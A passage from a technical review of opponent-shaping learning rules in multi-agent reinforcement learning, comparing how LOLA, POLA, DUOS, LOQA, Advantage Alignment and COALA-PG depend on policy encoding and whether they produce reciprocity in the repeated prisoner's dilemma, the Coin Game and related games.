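| Ordinary, in log-odds | *q*, 6 times as fast | 92% |
| Natural, equal weights | *p*, 2.2 times as fast | 0% |
| Natural, visit weights | *q*, 13 times as fast | 95% |

With equal weights, the product *p*(1 − *q*) stays at 0.441 during learning. As *q* falls to zero, *p* falls to 0.44, and reciprocity never reaches the 0.5 needed to make cooperation worthwhile. With visit weights, the log-odds of *p* and *q* fall by equal amounts, and learning stops near *p* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.47. Both rules are invariant, so encoding cannot explain why the pair with visit weights cooperates while the pair with equal weights defects.

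Visit weights are not always better for cooperation, because they can greatly weaken tit-for-tat's threat to punish defection. Suppose *p* is 0.999 and *q* is 0.1, so both agents cooperate in 99% of rounds. Forgiving a defection is then profitable because it ends a cycle of retaliation, so each agent's own gradient raises *q*. With equal weights, *q* rises only from 0.100 to 0.101 because defections are so rare, but with visit weights it rises to 0.50. Both pairs end up cooperating almost all the time. However, a player who always defects would earn −1.8 per round against the agents with equal weights and −1 against those with visit weights, as much as it would earn by steadily cooperating.

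For LOLA agents, the shaping term pushes *q* down, which helps preserve the threat. Agent 1's own weights multiply its whole update in each situation, so in a table they affect how quickly the threat grows or weakens but not the direction of the change. The weights it assumes for agent 2 affect only the shaping term, so they can change the direction. In larger games, equal weights may be impractical because there are too many situations to list. A programmer who averages over sampled games gets visit weights by default.

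When *F*₂ uses visit weights, it depends on both agents' policies, because both affect how often agent 2 meets each situation. When agent 1 differentiates through agent 2's predicted step, it can either include the effect of its own behaviour on *F*₂ or treat *F*₂ as a constant. Both versions are invariant, but including the effect more accurately predicts a learner that uses visit weights, because the visits then cancel out of agent 2's step. Treating *F*₂ as a constant wrongly implies that agent 1 can slow agent 2's learning in a situation by making that situation rarer.

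The two versions can change *p* in opposite directions. At *p* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.55, with long-run average payoffs and the original first-order LOLA rule, an agent that treats *F*₂ as a constant raises *p* once the lookahead rate exceeds 0.77. An agent that includes the effect on *F*₂ raises *p* only above 1.32. At a lookahead rate of 1, the first agent therefore becomes more cooperative after cooperation, while the second becomes less so.

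## Proximal and function-space updates

Natural gradients make only small steps independent of the encoding, but a learning-aware agent has to predict a fairly large step by its opponent. One solution is to define an update by its result. A proximal update chooses the new policy by solving a minimization problem. A function-space update first specifies how the policy's outputs should change, then looks for parameters that produce that change.

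### From gradient steps to proximal steps

It is easier here to work with losses, *L* = −*V*, which the agents minimize. The proximal operator takes a current point *v* and returns

prox(*v*) = argmin<sub>*x*</sub> [ *f*(*x*) + ‖*x* − *v*‖²/(2λ) ]

where argmin means the *x* that makes the bracket smallest. The first part rewards a low loss and the second penalizes distance from *v*. A larger λ makes the penalty weaker and the move longer.

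Now replace *f* with its straight-line approximation at *v*, which is *f*(*v*) + ∇*f*(*v*)ᵀ(*x* − *v*). The slope of the bracket is then ∇*f*(*v*) + (*x* − *v*)/λ, and setting it to zero gives

*x* = *v* − λ∇*f*(*v*)

This is an ordinary gradient step with step size λ. If *x* is a vector of policy parameters, the step depends on how the policy is encoded, because the penalty measures distance between parameter vectors and the approximation is linear only in those parameters. Replacing the penalty with a divergence between policies, while keeping the linear approximation, gives the natural gradient for small steps. Removing the approximation as well makes the result independent of the encoding for steps of any size.

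For example, suppose an agent cooperates with probability *p*₀ in a single situation, its return has a constant slope *g* in that probability, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. The proximal update satisfies

*p* = *p*₀ + (*g*/β) *p*(1 − *p*)

A natural-gradient step in probabilities has the same form, with *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) in place of *p*(1 − *p*). The ratio *g*/β corresponds to the learning rate times the slope, so we can reuse the earlier example with *p*₀ = 0.9:

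| Update | *g*/β = −0.3 | *g*/β = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, in probabilities | 0.873 | 0.63 |
| Natural gradient, in log-odds | 0.870 | 0.31 |
| Proximal, in either | 0.865 | 0.29 |

The proximal update also keeps the probability strictly between 0 and 1, because the penalty grows without limit near both ends.

### Ideal POLA

Zhao and colleagues built their method, proximal LOLA or POLA, by replacing both of LOLA's gradient steps with proximal ones. Let *a* and *b* be candidate parameters for agents 1 and 2, and let *D* be a divergence between policies. For each *a* that it considers, agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will move to

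*b*\*(*a*) = argmin<sub>*b*</sub> [ *L*²(π<sub>*a*</sub>, π<sub>*b*</sub>) + β<sub>in</sub> *D*(π<sub>θ²</sub>, π<sub>*b*</sub>) ]

Agent 1 then chooses its own new parameters, taking that response into account:

θ¹ ← argmin<sub>*a*</sub> [ *L*¹(π<sub>*a*</sub>, π<sub>*b*\*(*a*)</sub>) + β<sub>out</sub> *D*(π<sub>θ¹</sub>, π<sub>*a*</sub>) ]

The inner penalty β<sub>in</sub> acts like the lookahead rate in reverse, since a larger penalty shortens the predicted step. The outer penalty β<sub>out</sub> limits agent 1's own step. If we use linear approximations for both objectives and squared distances between parameters for both penalties, we recover LOLA.

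Zhao and colleagues proved that this update is invariant, meaning that equal policies before the update lead to equal policies after it. The inner problem depends on agent 2's current parameters only through the policy they encode, so two parameter lists that encode the same policy give the same problem and the same predicted response to every *a*. The outer problem therefore depends on the current parameters only through the two agents' current policies, so its solution is also the same.

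The theorem compares two lists of parameters within one encoding. The argument also applies to two different encodings if they can express the same policies, because both minimizations are then over the same set. A small network and a large one may not express the same policies, so their updates can differ.

The proof also assumes that each minimization has a unique solution, but it works just as well if all the solutions encode the same policy. This matters for the networks that motivated the method, where many lists of weights encode the same policy and no solution is unique. A problem arises only when two different policies tie for the minimum. Such ties are more likely when the inner penalty is weak, because agent 2's predicted move is then close to its best response. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a reactive policy switches from constant defection to steady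 cooperation when the policy's reciprocity passes about one half, so a tiny change in agent 1's candidate policy can greatly change the prediction.

Ideal POLA is invariant to parameterization in a wider sense than any gradient method. A gradient learner using the earlier toy network gets stuck at weights of (0, 0) but not at (1, 0), although both encode the same policy. Ideal POLA treats these two starting points alike because it minimizes over all available policies and does not need a gradient.

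The tandem game shows what this invariance leaves unchanged. As before, we let each rider's force vary around the intended one with a standard deviation of 1, so that the KL divergence is half the squared change in force. Both minimizations then have unique solutions, and we can solve them by hand. The riders stop where

*x* + *y* = 1 + 2/β<sub>in</sub> + 4/β<sub>in</sub>²

With β<sub>in</sub> = 20, which corresponds to a lookahead rate of 0.05, riders using ideal POLA stop at 1.11 whether the programmer stores the forces or half the forces. Riders using LOLA stopped at 1.12 or 2.11, depending on that choice. But naive learners stop at 1, where the total loss is zero, so riders using ideal POLA still tend to act as if the other will give way, as they do with LOLA. With β<sub>in</sub> = 2, riders using ideal POLA would stop at 3 with a total loss of 12, under every encoding.

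### What the practical versions give up

Solving the two nested problems exactly is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues developed approximations.

Outer POLA is for games where the agents can calculate their returns exactly. Agent 1 repeatedly takes gradient steps on its penalized objective until its candidate policy stops changing. The penalty is the KL divergence averaged equally over all situations. Agent 1 still predicts that agent 2 will take a single ordinary gradient step. Outer POLA therefore removes agent 1's conversion matrix *G*₁ but keeps agent 2's, *G*₂.

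That omission is significant because *G*₂ is the matrix that moves the fixed points. In the tandem game, outer POLA stops at 1.12 or 2.11 depending on the units, as LOLA does, because the outer penalty has zero gradient at the current policy and so cannot affect where learning stops. Outer POLA mainly corrects the path an agent takes. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this may be the more useful correction, since much of the harm from the transformed table came from turning the agent's own first step away from reciprocity.

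POLA-DiCE is for games where agents must estimate their returns by playing. It approximates both minimizations with a fixed number of gradient steps and averages the KL divergence over the situations that come up in the sampled games. This average gives more weight to frequent situations, so the invariant rule that POLA-DiCE approximates differs from outer POLA's.

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used 2 inner steps and 200 outer steps. The inner penalty has zero slope at agent 2's current policy, so the first inner step is an ordinary gradient step and the penalty affects only the second. More inner steps would bring the prediction closer to the proximal one, but agent 1 has to differentiate through all of them, which uses memory and so limits how many games can be sampled. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of outer steps mattered more than the number of inner steps.

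The method also requires a lot of simulation. Each outer step uses three batches of 2,000 games, so one update of 200 steps takes 600 batches. With 50 rounds per game, that is 60 million simulated rounds. Reusing the same games for several outer steps greatly reduces the number of rounds, but agents trained this way learned reciprocity much less consistently.

Both versions start their gradient steps from the current weights, so they lose the wider invariance of the ideal update. When the toy network's weights are (0, 0), the penalized objective has zero gradient, just like the original objective, so neither version would change the weights.

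### Memory-one results

Zhao and colleagues tested outer POLA on the same games and encodings as LOLA. At a cooperation factor of 1.33, pairs of agents ended with these average probabilities of cooperating over 20 runs:

| Encoding | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of log-odds | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Transformed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

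All three encodings now lead to reciprocity, whereas LOLA defected with the transformed table and rarely cooperated with the network. The policies are more forgiving than tit-for-tat. If we read each row as a single policy, these agents would still cooperate in about 12%, 4% and 20% of later rounds against a player who always defects. Even at 20%, that player would earn only about 0.14 per round, compared with 0.33 from mutual cooperation, so the threat of punishment is still effective.

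A fully invariant rule with fixed settings would produce three identical rows, but these rows differ clearly, most of all after CD. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the lookahead rate and the outer penalty for each encoding, so the table shows that outer POLA can reach reciprocity in all three encodings, but not that it can do so with a single setting.

The remaining dependence matters more when the payoffs are less favourable. At a factor of 1.1:

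| Encoding | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of log-odds | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Transformed table | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The network does about as well as the plain table, but the transformed table does much worse. Two agents following the transformed table's average policy would soon stop cooperating, though that average probably combines runs in which the agents learned to reciprocate with runs in which they did not. At 1.25 the transformed table still reached cooperation probabilities of 1.00 after CC and 0.97 after DC, so its performance seems to break down only below that value.

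The opponent's ordinary gradient step is a likely cause. At 1.1, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff more and raises its opponent's less than at 1.33, so shaping has to be stronger. For tabular policies that play at random, the first-order formulas imply that the lookahead rate must be about twice as high as at 1.33 before shaping outweighs the agent's own gradient. A higher rate lengthens the predicted step, which increases the effect of the distortion in *G*₂.

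The earlier opponent-model experiment, in which only the encoding of the opponent model varies, tests the other half of the method. Here Zhao and colleagues used 100 to 200 penalized inner steps and a single outer step, again with a factor of 1.33:

| Encoding of the opponent model | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of log-odds | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
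| Transformed table | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The first two rows agree to two decimal places, and the third is close. With LOLA, the transformed model reduced cooperation after CC to 0.23. This contrast is the best evidence that a proximal prediction removes most of the dependence on how an agent models its opponent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to using too few inner steps for full invariance.

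None of the reported POLA experiments ran both loops close to convergence. Outer POLA runs the agent's own step close to convergence, and the opponent-model test comes nearer to convergence for the opponent's step. Ideal POLA therefore remains untested, even in the simplest version of the game.

### Policies with longer memories

In the next experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared POLA-DiCE with LOLA-DiCE, its counterpart without the penalties or repeated outer steps. The agents could respond to the whole history of the game because their policies were gated recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past rounds forward. They estimated their returns from sampled games with a factor of 1.33.

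Over 10 runs, POLA-DiCE agents almost always learned to cooperate with each other, and their rewards approached those of full cooperation. LOLA-DiCE agents sometimes learned reciprocity but often learned to always defect. Against a fixed opponent that always defected, the POLA-DiCE agents also defected with high probability, so they had not become unconditional cooperators. Agents that had to model their opponents from observed actions did about as well as agents that could read their opponents' parameters, though the modeling agents observed 200 batches of 2,000 games between updates.

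Results were similar in the Coin Game, where POLA-DiCE agents earned close to the cooperative maximum of one third of a point per step, while LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to take every coin. Opponent modelling reduced cooperation slightly, even with four inner steps and a heavier inner penalty.

This seems to conflict with the original Coin Game result, in which LOLA agents mostly took coins of their own colour. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two results are not comparable, since the original code always broke ties in favour of the red agent. They consider the original results irreproducible once this is fixed. They also used a different estimator, shorter games and larger networks. The evidence that LOLA produces cooperation between networks in this game is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

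In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) later evaluated ten trained POLA agents in the Coin Game. Against an opponent that always defects, the agents averaged −0.03 per step, close to the best possible score of about 0. Training POLA took 8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 2 hours for the paper's own method.

It is less clear how much of POLA-DiCE's advantage comes from invariance. LOLA-DiCE takes one outer step per update, whereas POLA-DiCE takes 200 while a penalty keeps it near its old policy. Similar penalties stabilize ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, and LOLA-DiCE's training in the Coin Game was highly unstable, so the advantage may come partly from added stability. POLA-DiCE also takes only two inner steps, so its predicted opponent step probably still depends on the encoding. Tuning does not seem to explain the gap, since Zhao and colleagues tried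 eight inner learning rates for LOLA-DiCE in the full-history game and did little tuning of POLA-DiCE. A comparison with a version of LOLA whose penalty measured distance in parameters would separate the effect of invariance from that of the penalty, but they did not report one.

### Steering the outputs directly

A function-space update achieves invariance differently. In *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023) distinguish the parameters θ that a player adjusts from the latent strategy *x* = χ(θ) that they produce. The losses depend only on the latent strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, *x* could be the five cooperation probabilities and θ the weights of a network.

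Let *J* be the matrix of slopes ∂*x*/∂θ, and let *g* be the slope of a player's loss with respect to its latent strategy. By the chain rule, the ordinary gradient is *J*ᵀ*g*. Preconditioned hidden gradient descent multiplies it by a pseudo-inverse:

θ ← θ − γ (*J*ᵀ*J*)⁺ *J*ᵀ*g*

where γ is now the step size. To first order, multiplying the parameter change by *J* gives the change in the latent strategy, which is −γ*g*. The strategy therefore moves as if the player had adjusted it directly, whatever network lies underneath. As with natural gradients, this is exact only for very small steps and only where the parameters can move the strategy in every direction.

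The programmer still has to choose the latent strategy. For the two forgiving naive learners in the earlier example, hidden gradient descent with any suitable network would lead to defection if it steered the probabilities and to cooperation if it steered the log-odds.

Sakos and colleagues proved that their method converges to an equilibrium in games with a hidden monotone structure. A game is monotone if, for any two combinations of strategies *x* and *x*′,

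⟨*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*), *x*′ − *x*⟩ ≥ 0

where *g* now collects the slopes of all the players' losses and the angle brackets denote an inner product. For a single player this just means that the loss is convex. If the left side is always at least a fixed positive multiple of ‖*x*′ − *x*‖², the game is strongly monotone and has exactly one equilibrium. With exact gradients, the distance to it then shrinks by a constant factor per step. In a congestion game with 30 players, each controlled by a small network, ordinary gradient descent failed to reach the equilibrium and the hidden version succeeded.

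The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not monotone. The equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set, so the point halfway between two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two tit-for-tat players. The policy halfway between these two cooperates with probability one half in the opening round and after the other player cooperates, and never cooperates after the other player defects. Its reciprocity of 0.5 is just below the threshold of about 0.52, so either player would gain by switching to always defecting, and the halfway point is not an equilibrium.

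Using log-odds as the latent strategy does not help. If two players use any reactive policies with reciprocity exactly at the threshold, neither has a reason to change. In log-odds, these policies lie along a curve, so they do not form a convex set.

Guaranteed convergence to an equilibrium would not secure cooperation, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. For example, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is a monotone game whose only equilibrium is mutual defection.

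D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, describe hidden gradient descent in a form similar to POLA. The method first sets a target for the outputs, *x* − γ*g*, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared distance to it. One step of the Gauss-Newton method, which treats the network as linear in its weights and solves the resulting least-squares problem, gives exactly the hidden gradient update. More steps or another optimizer can bring the outputs closer to the target.

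Stopping each fit early is riskier with several players than with one. For a single smooth loss, D'Orazio and colleagues proved that learning still converges, given suitable step sizes, if every fit removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess squared error. They also constructed a very well-behaved (strongly monotone) two-player game in which every fit removes half of that error but the players still spiral away from the equilibrium, however small the steps. POLA's truncated loops may not fail in the same way, but the example is a reason not to assume that an approximately invariant update will end up near the exact one.

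### A learned change in log-odds

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026) introduces DUOS, which uses a function-space update without deriving it from any gradient. A separate network, trained in advance, supplies the learning rule.

After each 20-round match, this rule network receives a summary of each of the five situations, including how often the situation came up, how often the opponent cooperated in it, the agent's own probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. It also has a memory of earlier matches. For each situation, it outputs a change of between −1 and 1 in the agent's log-odds of cooperating.

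A second network holds the agent's policy. DUOS fits it to the new log-odds with three damped Gauss-Newton steps, each of which uses the parameter change

δ = *J*ᵀ(*JJ*ᵀ + Λ)⁻¹*u*

where *u* is the remaining change in log-odds and Λ is a damping term. Without damping, this is the hidden gradient update with *u* in place of −γ*g*. The damping is about a millionth of the typical size of the matrix, and the policy network has 1,314 parameters to fit only five outputs, so the fit should normally be very close.

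The rule network never receives the policy network's weights, so two sets of weights that encode the same policy get the same targets after the same experience, and the updated policies differ only by fitting error. This makes DUOS very nearly invariant to parameterization by construction in small games. The Coin Game has too many situations for separate targets, so the experiments there used a version that rescales parts of an ordinary policy gradient. That version is not invariant, and it did not shape its opponents because it learned to leave the gradient almost unchanged.

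### POLA in the DUOS tournament

LOLA's weak self-play score with plain tables, mentioned earlier, comes from this study's tournaments. The other entrants included DUOS itself and a variant of POLA, which like LOLA had to model its opponents from observed actions. Each pairing played 50 matches and the agents updated their policies after every match. The scores below run from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best:

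| Game | LOLA, against others | POLA variant, against others | LOLA, self-play | POLA variant, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.659 | 0.386 | 0.428 | 0.058 |
| Chicken | 0.690 | 0.005 | 0.516 | 0.079 |
| Stag hunt | 0.868 | 0.925 | 0.554 | 0.782 |
| Matching pennies | 0.350 | 0.708 | – | – |

Matching pennies is zero-sum, so self-play scores would be uninformative there. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5 and a lone cooperator 0. LOLA averaged 1.96 per round against the other entrants, and the POLA variant averaged 1.79.

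This is a poor result for a method designed to cooperate more reliably than LOLA, but the variant is a reconstruction that differs from POLA in several ways. The variant combines outer POLA with a fitted opponent model, so it still predicts an ordinary gradient step for the opponent. The researchers checked outer POLA against the published code, but not the combination. They took the step sizes and penalty from Zhao and colleagues' settings and rescaled them for the new payoffs.

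The opponent model may have been a particular weakness because it took 50 fitting steps after the first match but only one after each later match, so it could easily lag behind an opponent that was also learning. Zhao and colleagues' directly fitted models did not have this problem.

Both entrants also used plain tables, the encoding in which LOLA already works well. The tournament therefore did not test POLA's main advantage. But LOLA had the same observations and the same short matches, so the result is some evidence that a proximal update does not help, and may hurt, when the encoding is not the problem.

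Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the POLA variant earned 3.75 per round and left its opponent with 1.26, while LOLA earned 2.90 and left its opponent with 2.60. The variant was therefore much better than LOLA at shaping a naive learner to its own advantage. But it did badly against itself in both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, where two players who each expect the other to give way can do a lot of damage. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that outer POLA optimizes its policy more fully against an imagined naive opponent than LOLA does with its single step, so it may get stuck in the extortion stage.

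### Invariance and cooperation

Invariance requires two encodings to lead to the same policy, but it doesn't restrict what that policy is. A naive learner with exact natural gradients is invariant for small steps and still learns to defect when it starts from random play. Ideal POLA would do the same if its inner penalty were large enough that the predicted opponent's policy barely changed. The earlier threshold for natural gradients suggests that, in the original game with both agents weighting all situations equally, this happens once β<sub>in</sub> is about 60.

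DUOS is a clearer case, because the same nearly invariant rule produces both exploitation and cooperation. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both players at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over the whole series, DUOS averaged a payoff of 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.90, less than the 1 it would have earned from constant mutual defection.

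To check whether DUOS's final policy alone could explain this, the researchers held that policy fixed from the first match while the same naive learner trained against it. The learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had to keep changing its policy to maintain its opponent's cooperation, which is good evidence of opponent shaping.

When DUOS played copies of itself, both players cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. This probably owes a lot to how the researchers trained the rule. In self-play, which initially made up 40% of the training mixture, they credited each copy with the average of both copies' returns, so a copy gained nothing in training by taking from the other. Against naive learners, they credited DUOS with its own return alone. The function-space update made the rule nearly independent of the policy network's weights in both cases, but the training objective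 rewarded cooperation with copies and exploitation of naive learners.

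## Methods that do not differentiate through the opponent's parameters

LOLA and POLA predict the opponent's next policy by adjusting the parameters of the opponent or of a fitted model of it. Other shaping methods do not use these parameters. Instead, they assume that the opponent responds to payoffs in a certain way, train against opponents that actually adapt, or track what the opponent believes. The matrix *G*₂, which converts between encodings of the opponent, therefore does not appear in their updates. But each method still needs some account of how the opponent responds, and the agent still has to encode its own policy.

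### An opponent that responds to action values

LOQA, the method that Aghajohari and colleagues introduced, assumes that the opponent chooses actions according to their values. The action value *Q*²(*s*, *b*) is the return that agent 2 can expect if it takes action *b* in situation *s* and both agents then follow their current policies. LOQA models agent 2's policy as a softmax over these values:

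π̂²(*b* | *s*) = exp *Q*²(*s*, *b*) / Σ<sub>*b*′</sub> exp *Q*²(*s*, *b*′)

With two actions, the log-odds of cooperating are simply *Q*²(*s*, C) − *Q*²(*s*, D). Agent 1's later behaviour affects both values, so agent 1 can calculate how its own parameters influence agent 2's modelled choices. Its update follows

∇₁*V*¹ = E Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *A*¹<sub>*t*</sub> ∇₁[log π¹(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) + log π̂²(*b*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

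where the advantage *A*¹<sub>*t*</sub> measures how much better agent 1 can expect to do after round *t*'s moves than it could before them. The first logarithm gives the ordinary policy gradient and the second gives the shaping term. Agent 1 needs agent 2's rewards to estimate the action values, but not agent 2's policy parameters.

LOQA's softmax has no adjustable temperature. A more general version would use exp(β*Q*²), so that the log-odds of cooperating equal β times the difference in value between cooperating and defecting. As β increases from near zero, the modeled opponent goes from barely reacting to incentives to nearly always picking the better action.

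This β is closely related to the lookahead rate. If agent 2 takes a natural-gradient step in log-odds with visit weights and lookahead rate β, the step adds β[*Q*²(*s*, C) − *Q*²(*s*, D)] to its current log-odds. The softmax model instead sets the log-odds equal to that quantity, so agent 1 has the same influence on them in both cases. With exact values and the same discounting, the general softmax model therefore gives the same shaping term as first-order natural-gradient LOLA, provided that agent 1 includes its effect on agent 2's Fisher matrix. LOQA avoids dependence on the opponent's encoding by fixing a measure of policy change and a step size.

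In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA agents with a table of log-odds learned something close to tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that retaliation weakened if training continued too long, because the agents then cooperated in every game and rarely practised responding to defection. In the Coin Game, ten trained agents with recurrent networks averaged a reward of about 0.3 per step with each other and −0.05 against a constant defector. Unconditional cooperators averaged 0.35 with each other. All three LOQA runs passed a strict test of reciprocity on grids up to 6×6, whereas POLA and M-FOS failed it on every grid larger than 3×3. POLA and M-FOS used their published settings throughout, so better tuning might narrow this gap.

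### Products of advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA further. They start from the softmax with weight β, drop its denominator, and estimate the rest from single sampled games. The result is an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

*A*\*<sub>*t*</sub> = *A*¹<sub>*t*</sub> + βγ (Σ<sub>*k*<*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*−*k*</sup> *A*¹<sub>*k*</sub>) *A*²<sub>*t*</sub>

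The bracket adds up agent 1's past advantages. If the sum is positive, meaning the interaction has gone well for agent 1, the extra term favours actions that help agent 2. If the sum is negative, the term favours actions that hurt agent 2.

A two-round prisoner's dilemma shows how this produces reciprocity. We use the original payoffs with no discounting, and both agents play at random. Averaged over agent 2's move, cooperating in round two has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. The modified advantage of cooperating is therefore −0.5 + β*A*¹₁, where *A*¹₁ is agent 1's advantage in round one:

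| Round one | *A*¹₁ | Cooperating in round two, β = 0.2 | Cooperating in round two, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| CD | −1.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| DC | +1.5 | −0.2 | +2.5 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

With β = 2 the signs match tit-for-tat, but agent 1 learns to defect more in every case when β = 0.2. The extra push towards cooperation is three times as strong after DC as after CC, because *A*¹₁ includes what agent 1 gained by defecting. If agent 1 counted only the effect of agent 2's move, its advantage would be +1 in both cases. The difference arises because the method reuses one sampled game instead of averaging over agent 1's first move, as an exact calculation would.

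Agent 2's parameters do not appear in this calculation, so re-encoding them does not affect it. But the units of the payoffs matter in much the same way as the units of the parameters did. Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves both players' preferences and the game's equilibria unchanged, but it multiplies the product of advantages by a hundred and agent 1's own advantage by only ten. A weight of 0.2 then has the effect that a weight of 2 had before. LOLA is sensitive to the units of both the payoffs and the parameters, and Advantage Alignment removes only the sensitivity to parameter units.

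The weight β changed behaviour considerably in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents share six apple bushes and apples regrow only if others remain nearby. Duque and colleagues found that most runs with β = 0.5 ended with agents eating as fast as they could. At β = 1, they found agents that guarded their own bushes. At β = 2, most runs ended with agents that moved between bushes and left some apples to regrow. This last policy produced the highest group return, but greedy outsiders could exploit it.

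Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment, but only for policies parameterized so that the log-probability gradients for every action in every situation have length one and are perpendicular to each other. No ordinary policy satisfies this exactly. With two actions, for example, raising one probability lowers the other, so their gradients point in opposite directions. The proof is therefore better understood as an analogy between the two methods than as an exact equivalence.

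A second theorem, that the alignment term vanishes at every Nash equilibrium, holds for deterministic equilibria such as mutual defection but not in general. If it held in general, Advantage Alignment, unlike LOLA, would preserve the game's equilibria. The proof relies on an agent at equilibrium being indifferent between the actions it plays, but the advantages in the formula also depend on the other agent's move. Suppose both players' reciprocity is exactly at the threshold where neither gains by changing. Agent 1 still benefits whenever agent 2 happens to cooperate, and vice versa, so the products of the advantages are not zero and the term increases reciprocity.

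Ten Advantage Alignment runs with recurrent networks and 16-round games ended close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Commons Harvest, the best of ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a long-trained selfish baseline scores 1. No other method scored above 0.94. But neither LOQA nor Advantage Alignment passed the reproduction checks for the DUOS tournament, so these results need more independent support.

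Some of the cooperation may also come from estimation error. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of companies and investors facing climate risk, where it produced more total wealth than standard learners. They argue that the critic, the network that estimates future returns, lags behind an improving policy. As a result, past advantages look positive on average, and the alignment term rewards helping others regardless of how those others behaved. A perfect critic would remove this bias. If they are right, the critic's encoding could also affect cooperation by changing how quickly the critic catches up.

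### Learning from opponents that learn

Model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a whole series of games as one larger game. Each move in the larger game is a choice of policy for the next episode, and the opponent updates its own policy between episodes by whatever rule it uses. The agent maximizes its total return over *M* episodes:

E Σ<sub>*m*=1..*M*</sub> *V*¹(θ¹<sub>*m*</sub>, θ²<sub>*m*</sub>)

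Ordinary trial and error can solve this problem without differentiating the opponent's learning rule. In the formal version of M-FOS, though, the state of the larger game still consists of both agents' parameters, and a move is a new list of parameters for agent 1. SHAPER, which Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, merges the two levels into a single network that keeps a memory of earlier episodes and uses it to adapt its play. It trains the network with evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the return.

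In LOLA, agent 1 uses the opponent's encoding to predict how the opponent will learn. In M-FOS and SHAPER, the training opponents learn in some encoding of their own, and the agent experiences the consequences. Changing that encoding can still change which shaping strategy works, but here it does so by changing how the opponents actually learn.

COALA-PG, from Meulemans and colleagues, corrects a problem with how such methods assign credit. Real learners usually update on a batch of *B* parallel games. One action by agent 1 has only about a 1/*B* share in the opponent's next update, but that update affects all *B* games afterwards. COALA-PG therefore multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability in game *b* by

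(1/*B*) × (remaining return in this episode of game *b*) + (1/*B*) × Σ<sub>*b*′</sub> (return in later episodes of game *b*′)

and adds the results over all games instead of averaging them. The formula requires no second derivatives and no knowledge of the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning rule. M-FOS leaves out the first 1/*B*. With the batch of 16 used in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, it gives the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones, which can drown out the benefit of shaping.

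Meulemans and colleagues tested this with recurrent networks that could remember 20 episodes of 10 rounds each. Three quarters of each agent's training partners were naive learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents, and the agents had to infer from play which kind they faced. Over five runs, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule in the same network defected. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation from M-FOS with tabular policies, but they also used exact returns, so the switch from tables to a network may not be why the M-FOS agents defected. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the defection to the missing factor. They also found that the DiCE version of LOLA behaved the same way in these networks as it had with tables, which is some evidence that LOLA can still produce cooperation when the policy is a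 network.

COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, where two players harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and each player can briefly freeze the other. Agents trained with COALA-PG earned more than those trained with the alternative methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. In both games the naive learners had the same network architecture as the agents that shaped them, so the experiments do not show how well COALA-PG works against opponents that use another encoding.

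### Opponents that adapt during a game

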